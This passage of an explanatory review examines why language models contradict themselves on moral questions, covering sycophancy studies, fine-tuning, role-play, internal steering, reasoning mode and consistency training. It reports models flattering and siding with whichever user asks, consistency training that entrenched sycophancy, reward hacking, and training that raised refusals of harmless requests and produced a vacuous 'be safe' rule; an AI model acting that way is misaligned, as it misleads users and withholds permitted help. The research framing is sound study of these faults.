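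If someone asks each wording once, the chance of opposite verdicts is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If they ask the same wording twice, the chance is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, for the first wording and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, for the second. The table shows what happens at lower temperatures, assuming temperature affects the choice of stance as it would affect the choice between "yes" and "no" as a first word.

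| Temperature | First wording twice | Second wording twice | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 42% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 26% | 80% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the likelier stance for each wording, so it gives the same stance every time a wording is repeated but always disagrees across the two wordings, which favor different stances. Lowering the temperature would reduce disagreement if both wordings favored the same stance. For example, if the wordings gave stance A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, their answers would disagree 44% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never at zero.

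A test that only repeats a question can give a perfect score to a system that reverses its verdict whenever someone rewords the question. Real models show a milder form of this reversal. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study, GPT-4.1's verdicts hardly varied when the post stayed the same (average normalized entropy 0.043) but changed much more often when the viewpoint changed. Across the four models, 37.9% of dilemmas kept the same verdict after surface edits but not after a change of viewpoint.

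The two-stance system shows how contradictions can arise, but it doesn't explain where the stances come from or why a particular wording evokes one rather than the other. The table below separates what experiments have shown about each proposed cause from what researchers infer.

| Proposed cause | Shown by experiments | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting values in the training text | Little directly | Models contradict themselves because the texts do |
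| Siding with the user | Answers change with the user's stated view | This also explains flips when the user states no view |
| Fine-tuning | Agreement with users rises during training in small open models | Large commercial models develop in the same way |
| Role-play | Assigned characters change moral ratings | Ordinary wording evokes a character |

### Conflicting values in the training text

The training text contains arguments for and against comforting lies, so models plausibly learn both. The evidence for this is indirect. For instance, Ajayi and colleagues suggested this cause after finding weaker coherence on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts with different amounts of moral disagreement and compare their flip rates.

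Texts also disagree about facts, but the connections between facts may help a model resolve those disagreements. If two texts give different dates for the opening of a bridge, other texts about the last ferry or the first toll can show which date is right. A model that learns these connections predicts all of the texts better.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that language models may not be able to use some truths about values to fill gaps and correct errors in others. Hopes that models will represent the world accurately often rest on the assumption that they can do this because truths are consistent and support one another. But philosophers have given reasons to doubt that truths about values form such a system. For example, honesty and kindness may both matter without any further truth that ranks them in every case. To the extent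 that these doubts are right, Queloz argues, it will be harder for models to make progress in ethics, and people will have to do more of the deliberating themselves.

Queloz's argument depends on a disputed view of ethics. A utilitarian, for example, would say that a single principle connects moral truths. Even if Queloz is right, the lack of a system doesn't make opposite verdicts on the same case acceptable. A model also doesn't need a system of moral truths to be consistent, since it could follow an arbitrary rule such as "always tell the patient". The argument explains why learning from more text might not resolve the conflict between honesty and kindness, but not why a paraphrase would change which value the answer puts first.

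### Siding with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. A sycophantic model may contradict itself when two people on opposite sides of a dispute ask for its opinion.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,591 conflicts from the forum Am I the Asshole? The forum had sided with the poster in every one. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view, and 11 models judged both versions, answering only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). In one conflict, a daughter refused to help her mother after her mother called her young and stupid. GPT-4o told each of them that she was not at fault.

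On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of conflicts. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues concluded that models affirm whichever side the user takes instead of applying consistent values.

But clearing both parties is not always a contradiction, because both answers are true if nobody was at fault. The forum has a separate label for that verdict, but the models could not use it. A model may also favor one label regardless of the story. Yang and colleagues ran the same test on Tülu 3, a small open model, which cleared both parties in 99.7% of conflicts. It also answered "NTA" to 99.4% of posts in which the forum had blamed the person asking, so the first figure may reflect little more than a tendency to answer "NTA".

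*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the pairs with faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

Cheng and colleagues also retold the stories in the third person, so that the prompt no longer presented either party as the user. The rate fell from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. It should have fallen considerably if the models' answers were mainly tailored to please the person asking. The models may have been responding to a story that favored one party, whoever was telling it. They may also have still treated that party as the user, since some models went on addressing the person in the story as "you" in a related test.

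Clearer evidence comes from questions that stay the same while the user's stated opinion changes. Yang and colleagues gave models short autobiographies by people with views on politics, philosophy or language research, each followed by a question about one of those views. The final versions of three small open models agreed with the user in 92 to 94% of answers that took a side. If each question had equal numbers of users on both sides, at least 83% of pairs of users with opposing views would get opposite answers, each agreeing with the user who asked.

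Other studies find effects from subtler cues. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the same actions differently when replying to a user than when evaluating the actions independently. *SyPS* (2026) warns that testing with a single neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy, because real users often express confidence, distress or a wish for approval.

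### The same model in an app

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the test of both sides on newer models in April and May 2026, using 1,000 of the conflicts. It compared the consumer apps with the programming interface (API) that developers use. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

| Model | API, default settings | API, temperature zero | App |
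|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 10% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | not available | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 89% | 43% |

Setting the temperature to zero made little difference, which suggests that random sampling causes few of these double clearances. Repeating the questions would not have revealed them. Klem and Peters ran every pair three times in the apps, and 91.4% of pairs had the same result each time, whether the model cleared both parties or not. As in the two-stance system, answers can be stable for each wording and still conflict across wordings.

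The apps add their own instructions and other features, some of which may encourage warmth towards the user, but Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features mattered. They suggest that DeepSeek's lower rate in the app may partly reflect a greater emphasis on social harmony in China, where its developer is based. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because DeepSeek's API had by far the highest rate. Whatever the cause, tests through an API may give a poor estimate of how often the public gets conflicting advice.

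### What fine-tuning adds

Preference training is often suspected of causing sycophancy, because people tend to like answers that support them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the models. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers validated the user's feelings 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the rejected ones, and avoided direct guidance 58% of the time, compared with 54%. These differences are statistically significant but small, and they don't show what a model learns from the data.

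Yang and colleagues tested the models themselves at each stage of training. They chose SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, because their developers have released versions from intermediate stages. The table shows how often each version agreed with the user's stated opinion; 50% would be neutral.

| Model | Pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
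|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

All three models already favored the user's opinion after pretraining, and for two of them most of the further increase came before preference training began. OLMo 3's largest increase came later, in a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The early change was even sharper when users asked for advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the share of coherent answers that validated the user's feelings had risen from 37% to 81% for SmolLM3, from 47% to 84% for OLMo 3 and from 44% to 65% for Tülu 3. Preference training then raised that share for OLMo 3 and lowered it for the other two.

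This is good evidence that preference training alone is not to blame, at least in small models. But larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so people's preferences may have shaped the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check this.

Fine-tuning could also increase contradictions without making a model more sycophantic. If it makes the model more likely to take whichever stance a wording already favors, the effect is like lowering the temperature in the two-stance system. Answers then agree more often when a question is repeated and less often when it is reworded. This might help explain why Moore and colleagues found that base models were generally more consistent than their fine-tuned versions, but it is only a hypothesis.

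### Role-play

Doctors, priests, novelists and angry forum users all wrote parts of the training text. To predict what comes next, a model has to use clues about who is writing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a casual first-person account and a formal third-person one can contain the same moral facts but resemble very different parts of the training text. One version of the question about the dying patient might lead a model to continue as a medical ethicist would, and another as a sympathetic friend would.

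Experiments confirm that models can take on characters with different values. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) told 15 models to play each of 100 characters and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It has 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked every question ten times at a temperature of 0.1, and measured how much a model's ratings varied when the same character repeated a question and how much its average rating varied between characters.

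Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the steadiest repeats, with an average standard deviation of about 0.009 points, compared with about 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. But changing the character had a similar effect on every model, with standard deviations between about 0.66 and 1.04 points. Across the models, steadiness on repeats had almost no correlation with sensitivity to character (−0.03).

For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues also calculated how the results would change at other temperatures. As the temperature approached zero, the variation between repeats disappeared, but the differences between characters remained. The two-stance system behaves the same way, except that its remaining differences are between wordings.

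Costa and colleagues found that steadiness differs greatly between developers, while sensitivity to character differs little. They therefore attribute steadiness mainly to training after pretraining, and sensitivity to character mainly to pretraining. They did not compare models before and after each stage. Developers also use different pretraining data and methods, so the pattern can't show which stage is responsible.

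A model told to play two characters does not contradict itself when they disagree, any more than an actor does. Changing the character does not always reverse the verdict either. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), differences between groups of characters mostly affected how much blame models assigned, not whom they blamed. The experiments show that one model can express many sets of values, but it is still an inference that a model switches between them when a prompt is paraphrased and no character is assigned.

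### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for competing values in the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for seven base models and their fine-tuned versions. They gave each model short scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity, and averaged the numbers for each group of scenarios. They subtracted a comparison group's average from each value's average to get a direction for that value. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a value scored higher on its direction than other posts.

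The directions separated relevant posts from irrelevant ones for all five values in all seven base models, so models learn to represent several moral values before fine-tuning. In the weakest cases, a relevant post would outscore an irrelevant one only slightly more than 55% of the time. Fine-tuning strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened it for all five values in Qwen2.5-7B.

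Yu and colleagues also added these directions to the models' internal numbers while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and value, the ratings for that value rose or fell steadily with the amount added, which shows that the directions can affect answers. But a direction for care represents a topic or concern, not a verdict, and someone who cares about the dying patient could recommend either lying or telling the truth.

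Yang and colleagues found a direction for sycophancy in a similar way. On 20 prompts in which users sought approval for doubtful claims, work or plans, adding the direction raised SmolLM3's average sycophancy score from 23 to about 50 out of 100, while its coherence score fell only from about 92 to 90. Tülu 3's sycophancy score rose from about 22 to 42 with almost no change in coherence, but OLMo 3's hardly changed. In two of the three models, adding the direction could make answers far more sycophantic without making them read noticeably worse. The direction may partly represent saying the word "agree", since strong steering led models to choose it even when the user disagreed with the claim.

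The study by Yuan and colleagues, who could make one model favor either of two moral theories, is the closest match to the two-stance system. Like the other two studies, it changed a model's internal signals directly and did not test whether a paraphrase changes them in the same way. To test that, researchers could record the signals under two wordings that produce opposite verdicts, then copy the signals from one wording into the model as it processes the other. If the verdict changed to match, they would know which internal difference caused the contradiction.

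## Whether longer reasoning or consistency training helps

Reasoning mode makes some models' choices more orderly, but it can also move their advice away from the values they state. Training a model to give matching answers works fairly well on factual questions, but researchers have only begun to test it on values. Testing these remedies can also help show what causes contradictions. For example, if a contradiction disappears once a model learns to ignore the user's opinion, that opinion was probably part of the cause.

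### Reasoning mode and the value ladders

The best evidence for reasoning mode comes from the value ladders, in which one reason grows stronger from tier to tier. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning mode both off and on.

| Model | Strictly monotonic, off | Strictly monotonic, on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
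| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Strict monotonicity rose by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 models and by 2 to 4 points in Opus and Nemotron, but fell by 9 points in GLM. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning mode on did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 with it off, so Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more than size.

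However, the share of curves with a significant upward trend fell in all six models. A flat curve passes the monotonicity test but fails the trend test, so reasoning may have made some choices one-sided rather than better ordered. If all the lost trends came from curves that went flat, the flattening could account for about 9 points of Nano's 33-point gain, 12 of Mini's 20 and 11 of the full-size model's 17. Alternatively, reasoning may make repeated runs vary more, which would also reduce the number of significant trends.

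When the researchers turned on reasoning mode, they also switched to a prompt that told the model to reason carefully, so the gains may come partly from the new prompt.

GPT-5.4's score rose from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that reasoning can bring out an order that a model's values already have, but can't create one. That would fit the idea that some contradictions come from conflicting values in the training text, which more thinking would not resolve. But there was only one ladder about religion, so this is close to a guess.

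### Paraphrases with and without thinking

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking and three times without. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of these ten pairs in both modes. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from ten matching pairs to nine, and the other three models' counts stayed the same.

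Madur concludes that these models are robust to paraphrase, but ten pairs are too few to be sure. A model that changed its verdict on 26% of all pairs would still have about a 5% chance of giving matching verdicts on all ten. The test also left almost no room for thinking to improve consistency.

Turning thinking on changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models also named the moral theory behind each answer, and that label changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Madur takes this to mean that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. But labels were also less stable across three runs in the same mode, where a model's verdict varied in at most 7 scenarios and its label in 4 to 22. Labels had more room to vary because there were six to choose from and only two verdicts.

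Another ten scenarios came in three versions that differed in a detail such as a person's nationality, age or criminal record. With thinking on, the number of scenarios with conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. It stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. This is encouraging, but the net change is four scenarios across five models, and a criminal record might be a good reason for a different verdict.

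Thinking hardly changed how often the models agreed overall. On the 21 scenarios that had divided them without thinking, the average number of model pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur picked out these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so some increase was likely on any second test. With thinking, the models disagreed on four of the 79 scenarios on which they had all agreed before.

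Claude used an average of 33 thinking tokens, perhaps a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Claude's results therefore provide very little evidence about long reasoning.

### How reasoning can help and hurt at once

Rakshit and colleagues asked four models to write out four steps of reasoning before replying. This slightly worsened the match between advice and stated values in three of the models, while Gemini 3 Flash's alignment rate rose from 0.48 to 0.50. Asking for written steps is different from turning on a model's built-in reasoning mode.

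Reasoning also changes which values a model expresses. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored models' answers to survey questions on the same ten basic values that Rakshit and colleagues used. When models reasoned step by step, their scores rose most for hedonism and achievement and fell slightly for power. The researchers also placed the questions in situations that put pressure on the model. Reasoning reduced the effect of economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy by 10% to 14%, but increased the effect of risk by 13%.

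These results are compatible because they measure different kinds of consistency. Suppose a model says that honesty matters more than kindness. Without reasoning, it recommends telling a dying patient the truth in 60% of its answers under one wording of the question and 40% under another. With reasoning, it recommends the truth in 10% of its answers under both wordings. Reasoning has made its recommendations more consistent across wordings but less consistent with the value it stated.

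The model becomes more consistent across paraphrases, as the chance of opposite verdicts on the two wordings falls from 52% to 18%. But the share of answers that follow its stated principle falls from 50% to 10%. The model could also pass a monotonicity test by recommending the lie no matter how much the failed treatment costs.

Rakshit and colleagues had more success correcting the finished reply than correcting the reasoning. A program compared the values in GPT-4o's reply with the values the model had stated, then rewrote the reply. Two rounds raised the alignment rate from 0.45 to 0.58, while two rounds of correcting the reasoning raised it only from 0.43 to 0.44. The program used the same judge models that produced the final scores, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Excluding ties, people in blind comparisons preferred the rewritten replies 65% of the time and the replies based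 on corrected reasoning 60% of the time. The advantage of correcting the reply is therefore less clear when people judge the results.

### Majority votes

A majority vote over repeated answers can make contradictions between wordings more frequent, as a lower temperature can. The two-stance system favors the lie 80% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other. Taking a majority vote over 15 answers to each wording would raise the rate of opposite verdicts from 62% to 95%.

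Voting helps when both wordings favor the same verdict. If the model gives that verdict 80% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other, a vote over 15 answers to each wording reduces conflicts from 44% to 22%. A vote over answers to several different wordings could help whether or not the wordings favor the same verdict, because the result would depend less on which wording the user chose.

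Voting is unlikely to remove most of the flips van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they changed a story's viewpoint, because few of them came from random variation.

A vote can also produce a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly guess which emoji belonged with a social media post. The models repeated their most common answer more often than that answer was correct, by 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek-V3.

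### Rules in the prompt

A rule in the prompt can prevent a contradiction only if it determines the answer. "Always answer a patient's questions truthfully" requires the same answer under both wordings of the question about the dying patient. "Act with compassion" does not, because a model can describe either answer as compassionate.

There is little direct evidence on how well rules work. The gain that Bonagiri and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 may reflect only repeated wording, and Nokhiz and colleagues did not tell their models to follow a particular school of ethics.

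Prompts can change the values a model expresses. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift ten values in each of two small models, and judged that a prompt was enough in 13 of the 20 cases. Power and tradition were harder to shift in both models. But a model that a developer can steer so easily may also change its values in response to a user's wording.

A strict rule also has drawbacks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, models got fewer moral scenarios right when they had to follow one theory. The rule about truthful answers would make a model disregard a patient's request that her doctor keep bad news from her.

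### How consistency training works

Consistency training changes the model so that it gives matching answers to related prompts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired a plain factual question with a version that added a user's preference for a wrong answer. In their first method, the model answers the plain question, and the researchers then train it to give the same answer to the second version. Because the current model produces the target answers, the researchers don't have to write them or take them from an older, weaker model.

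The second method trains the model to produce similar activations (the numbers it computes internally) for the two prompts. It does this by reducing the average squared distance between the two sets of activations over the text the prompts share at the end. Before training, the researchers tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B by copying activations from the plain prompt into the model as it processed the prompt with the user's suggestion. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. This is good evidence that the differences in activations carried the user's influence, at least on factual questions, but nobody has shown the same for moral paraphrases.

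Both methods reduced sycophancy in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash without lowering their accuracy on ordinary questions. The test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions but used the same kind of cue. The first method worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers did not test either method on contested questions about values.

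Training on matching answers removes the effect of wording but leaves random variation. If it worked perfectly on the system above, the system would favor the lie 80% of the time under both wordings. Its answers to the two wordings would still conflict 32% of the time, down from 62%. A lower temperature or a majority vote could then remove most of the remaining conflicts.

### Rewarding answers that agree

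Developers can also reward agreement directly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should score groups of related answers together. One version of their proposal is to maximise

usual objective + λ × average of φ

where φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not, and λ sets how much consistency counts. In the earlier example of preference training, opposite verdicts earned 10 and the same verdict twice earned 9. Opposite verdicts would now earn 10 − λ, so consistency pays if λ is greater than 1. But recommending the lie twice earns exactly as much as recommending the truth twice, so the extra term does nothing to favor the better answer.

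The same formula can require answers to differ. In an example from Pres and colleagues, a model that accepts one of two contradictory statements should reject the other. Training for this could help with the tendency to answer "no" both when asked whether a hospital should allow something and when asked whether it should forbid it. Pres and colleagues argue for this kind of training but report no experiments on values.

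In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question in their own words and check that the answer stayed the same. The questions covered general knowledge and mathematics. Choi measured consistency by how much accuracy varied across three wordings of each question. On general knowledge, all three models became more consistent and more accurate. The table shows the results for mathematics, with this variation given as the average standard deviation in percentage points.

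| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Llama became more consistent but less accurate, and the opposite happened with Mistral. Llama's gain in consistency may be inflated, because Choi kept only questions on which the original Llama was inconsistent. Almost any change to the model would probably have made it look more consistent on those questions.

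### Training on rules and moral dilemmas

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Position*, deals more directly with values. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make its stated rules and behavior match. The model described how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately answered a request of that type. A jury of language models, each following a different ethical theory, scored how well the answer fitted the rule.

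Researchers could make a model more consistent by training it to change either its stated rules or its behavior. If its stated rule is to be honest but it recommends a comforting lie, they could train it to include exceptions in the rule or to recommend telling the truth.

Training the model's stated rules made them more informative about what it would refuse. Gemini used the rules to write new requests that the model should refuse under them, and the model refused 92% of these, up from 36% before training. Training the model's behavior instead raised the figure only to 62%. A comparison model scored slightly above 62%, although the judge used to train it had no access to the stated rules. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from ordinary feedback on the answers.

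Training the behavior also reduced the success rate of harmful requests in a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Agreement between rules and behavior improved even for two types of request left out of training. These requests tested when a model should refuse, which is only a small part of moral judgment.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote arguments, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for the better ones. Its judgments became more consistent under reordering. Two variants, one trained on synthetic dilemmas and the other without masking the model's thinking, gained just as much consistency but were more sycophantic. The researchers concluded that training can improve this kind of consistency without improving moral judgment.

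### Agreement on a bad answer

Consistency training can spread a fault that a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To test sycophancy, they used prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and asked whether it was right. Only a quarter of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. The two methods that Irpan and colleagues had tested increased it by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points.

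This result is compatible with the earlier success because the two studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues used models that usually answered the plain prompts well, so training copied good behavior to the other prompts. Africa and Mani used models that were already sycophantic, and the training targets were the models' own answers, which were often sycophantic too. Among Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 points in base versions and had almost no effect on versions already trained to follow instructions.

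The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is harder to remove because it takes a similar form each time, while reward hacking takes many forms. For the question about the dying patient, this means that training could strengthen a model's habit of recommending the lie if that habit is already stable.

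### Ignoring details that matter

Consistency training requires someone to decide which details a model should learn to ignore. One of Africa and Mani's training pairs asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The second version of the question adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and training teaches the model to answer as if the user had not said so. Ignoring this may be wise for an emergency fund, but a financial adviser would normally want to know a client's attitude to risk. A model trained the same way on medical questions might learn to ignore a patient's statement that she wants the truth.

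Pres and colleagues accept in *Position* that consistency training could make models too rigid, and they don't argue for perfect consistency. They also warn that a model could avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers. Something similar happened while they were developing *Self-CTRL*, when models often ended up saying they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That principle fits almost any behavior, so it predicts very little. To prevent this, they had to add other rewards and more specific questions, and include both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer.

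Consistency may also not extend to new kinds of rewording. Choi tested the models on new questions, but the same two language models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing. Neither Choi nor Irpan and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of change helps with another, such as retelling a story in the third person. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) mentions a newer method that doesn't need exact pairs of prompts, which could make it easier to train on a wider range of changes.

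Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders as a reward in training. This could teach models to respond to the strength of a reason as well as to ignore irrelevant wording. But a reward for strict monotonicity alone would also favor flat curves.

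## Whether inconsistency shows imitation of moral reasoning

When a model recommends the comforting lie under one wording of a question and the truth under another, it is tempting to conclude that it only imitates moral reasoning. In its simplest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who reasons from a value treats relevantly similar cases alike.
2. Language models often treat relevantly similar cases differently.
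3. So in those cases they are not reasoning from a value.
4. Their answers still read like moral reasoning, so the answers copy its form without its substance.

Inconsistency is weaker evidence that a model is imitating moral reasoning than it seems. People who hold values also contradict themselves, and a model could contradict itself because it contains several stances that are each consistent but conflict with one another. There is better evidence that models can explain things they don't fully understand, but most of it doesn't concern inconsistency about values.

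### Whether holding a value requires consistency

If reasoning from a value required perfect consistency, people wouldn't do it either. The people Moore and colleagues tested were no more consistent than large models. The argument that inconsistency shows imitation could use a weaker premise, that anyone who reasons from a value usually treats similar cases alike, but it would then depend on how often a reasoner and an imitator would each contradict themselves.

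Suppose, for illustration, that a reasoner who makes occasional mistakes reverses its verdict on 10% of paraphrases, and an imitator does so on 30%. If both are equally likely beforehand, a model that reverses two verdicts out of ten is only about 1.2 times as likely to be the imitator as the reasoner. With four reversals, it is about 18 times as likely. Nobody can measure the real rates without first knowing which systems are imitators, and a good imitator of consistent writers might rarely contradict itself.

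*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Someone who can add still makes mistakes, so one success or failure doesn't prove whether a capacity is present. A model's performance can depend on the format of the prompt or limits on the output. For example, a base model may be unable to answer a test question in the required format, but still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

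Calling an inconsistency a performance error is more plausible for some failures than for others. We call a person's wrong sum a slip because we can point to tiredness or distraction, and because the person usually corrects it on a second look. Paraphrasing a short question doesn't make it harder, so if a model then reverses its answer, anyone who calls the reversal a performance error needs to explain what went wrong.

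There is good evidence that the way researchers ask questions can hide a model's knowledge. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a test for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. They had models write such lists instead of analysing the dilemmas. The table shows how four of the models scored against the philosophers' lists on 100 dilemmas.

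| Model | Score for its analysis | Score for its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The models could list many considerations that they left out of their analyses. But an imitator could also list the points that people usually raise, because those points appear often in the training text. The smallest model did nearly as well as the largest, which suggests that writing the lists requires more knowledge than judgment. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

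The philosopher Seth Lazar also answers the objection that people are inconsistent too. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he points out that institutions and other people keep human inconsistency in check, and argues that human limits shouldn't cap our ambitions for AI. This is a good reason to demand more consistency from a model before relying on it, but it gives us no reason to think that a model that falls short is imitating moral reasoning.

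A person can also hold a value and fail to act on it, as when someone who believes in honesty tells lies. Lazar distinguishes being able to recognize which actions the reasons support from being disposed to take those actions. Snoswell and colleagues think models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behavior. If so, an agent that acts inconsistently may still understand the reasons well.

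### Whether the answers come from one reasoner

Some current models reverse their verdicts when the prompt is reworded, so the second step of the argument holds at least for them. It is harder to determine whether these reversals mean that no reasoning took place.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives as one obstacle to measuring moral competence. Two doctors in one hospital might disagree about comforting lies, and each might apply their own view consistently. A patient who asked both would get contradictory advice, even though neither doctor was imitating moral reasoning. A model's contradictory answers could similarly come from different perspectives that are each consistent.

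Lazar describes a base model as something like billions of possible characters at once, and later training as bringing one of them forward. The value ladders led Lazar to suspect that this character is stable only on subjects close to that training, and that on others the model falls back on the original mixture. This would explain why models can be steady on one subject and erratic on another, but it is untested, and part of the evidence is doubtful. Lazar cites GLM-4.5 Base's low score for strict monotonicity, but the model doesn't look chaotic, since most of its curves had a significant upward trend.

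It is also unclear which output should count as the model's answer. Lazar asks whether it is a single sample or the result that many samples converge on, and expects that repeated sampling will soon produce a fairly coherent moral agent even while single samples vary. That would require the samples to converge on the same verdict when the question is worded differently. But in the two-stance system, voting over repeated answers to each wording made contradictions between wordings more frequent.

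Anyone who uses the idea of several stances to defend models can still say that some reasoning may lie behind each answer, but must give up the claim that the model as a whole holds a value. The idea doesn't rule out imitation either, since a novelist can write convincing speeches for both doctors without sharing either view.

### The facsimile problem

In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) make the best-known case for caution, which starts from a distinction between moral performance and moral competence rather than from inconsistency. Moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The two are hard to tell apart because a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding, a difficulty they call the facsimile problem.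 *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) likewise says that nothing in the design of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning shown in the answer.

This claim is about what the evidence can show. It doesn't imply that every model is a facsimile, and it applies equally to a model that never contradicts itself. Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, goes further. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though future ones might, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of May's university. May also notes that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist. That preference is evidence of performance, and it would be the same if the model were a very good facsimile.

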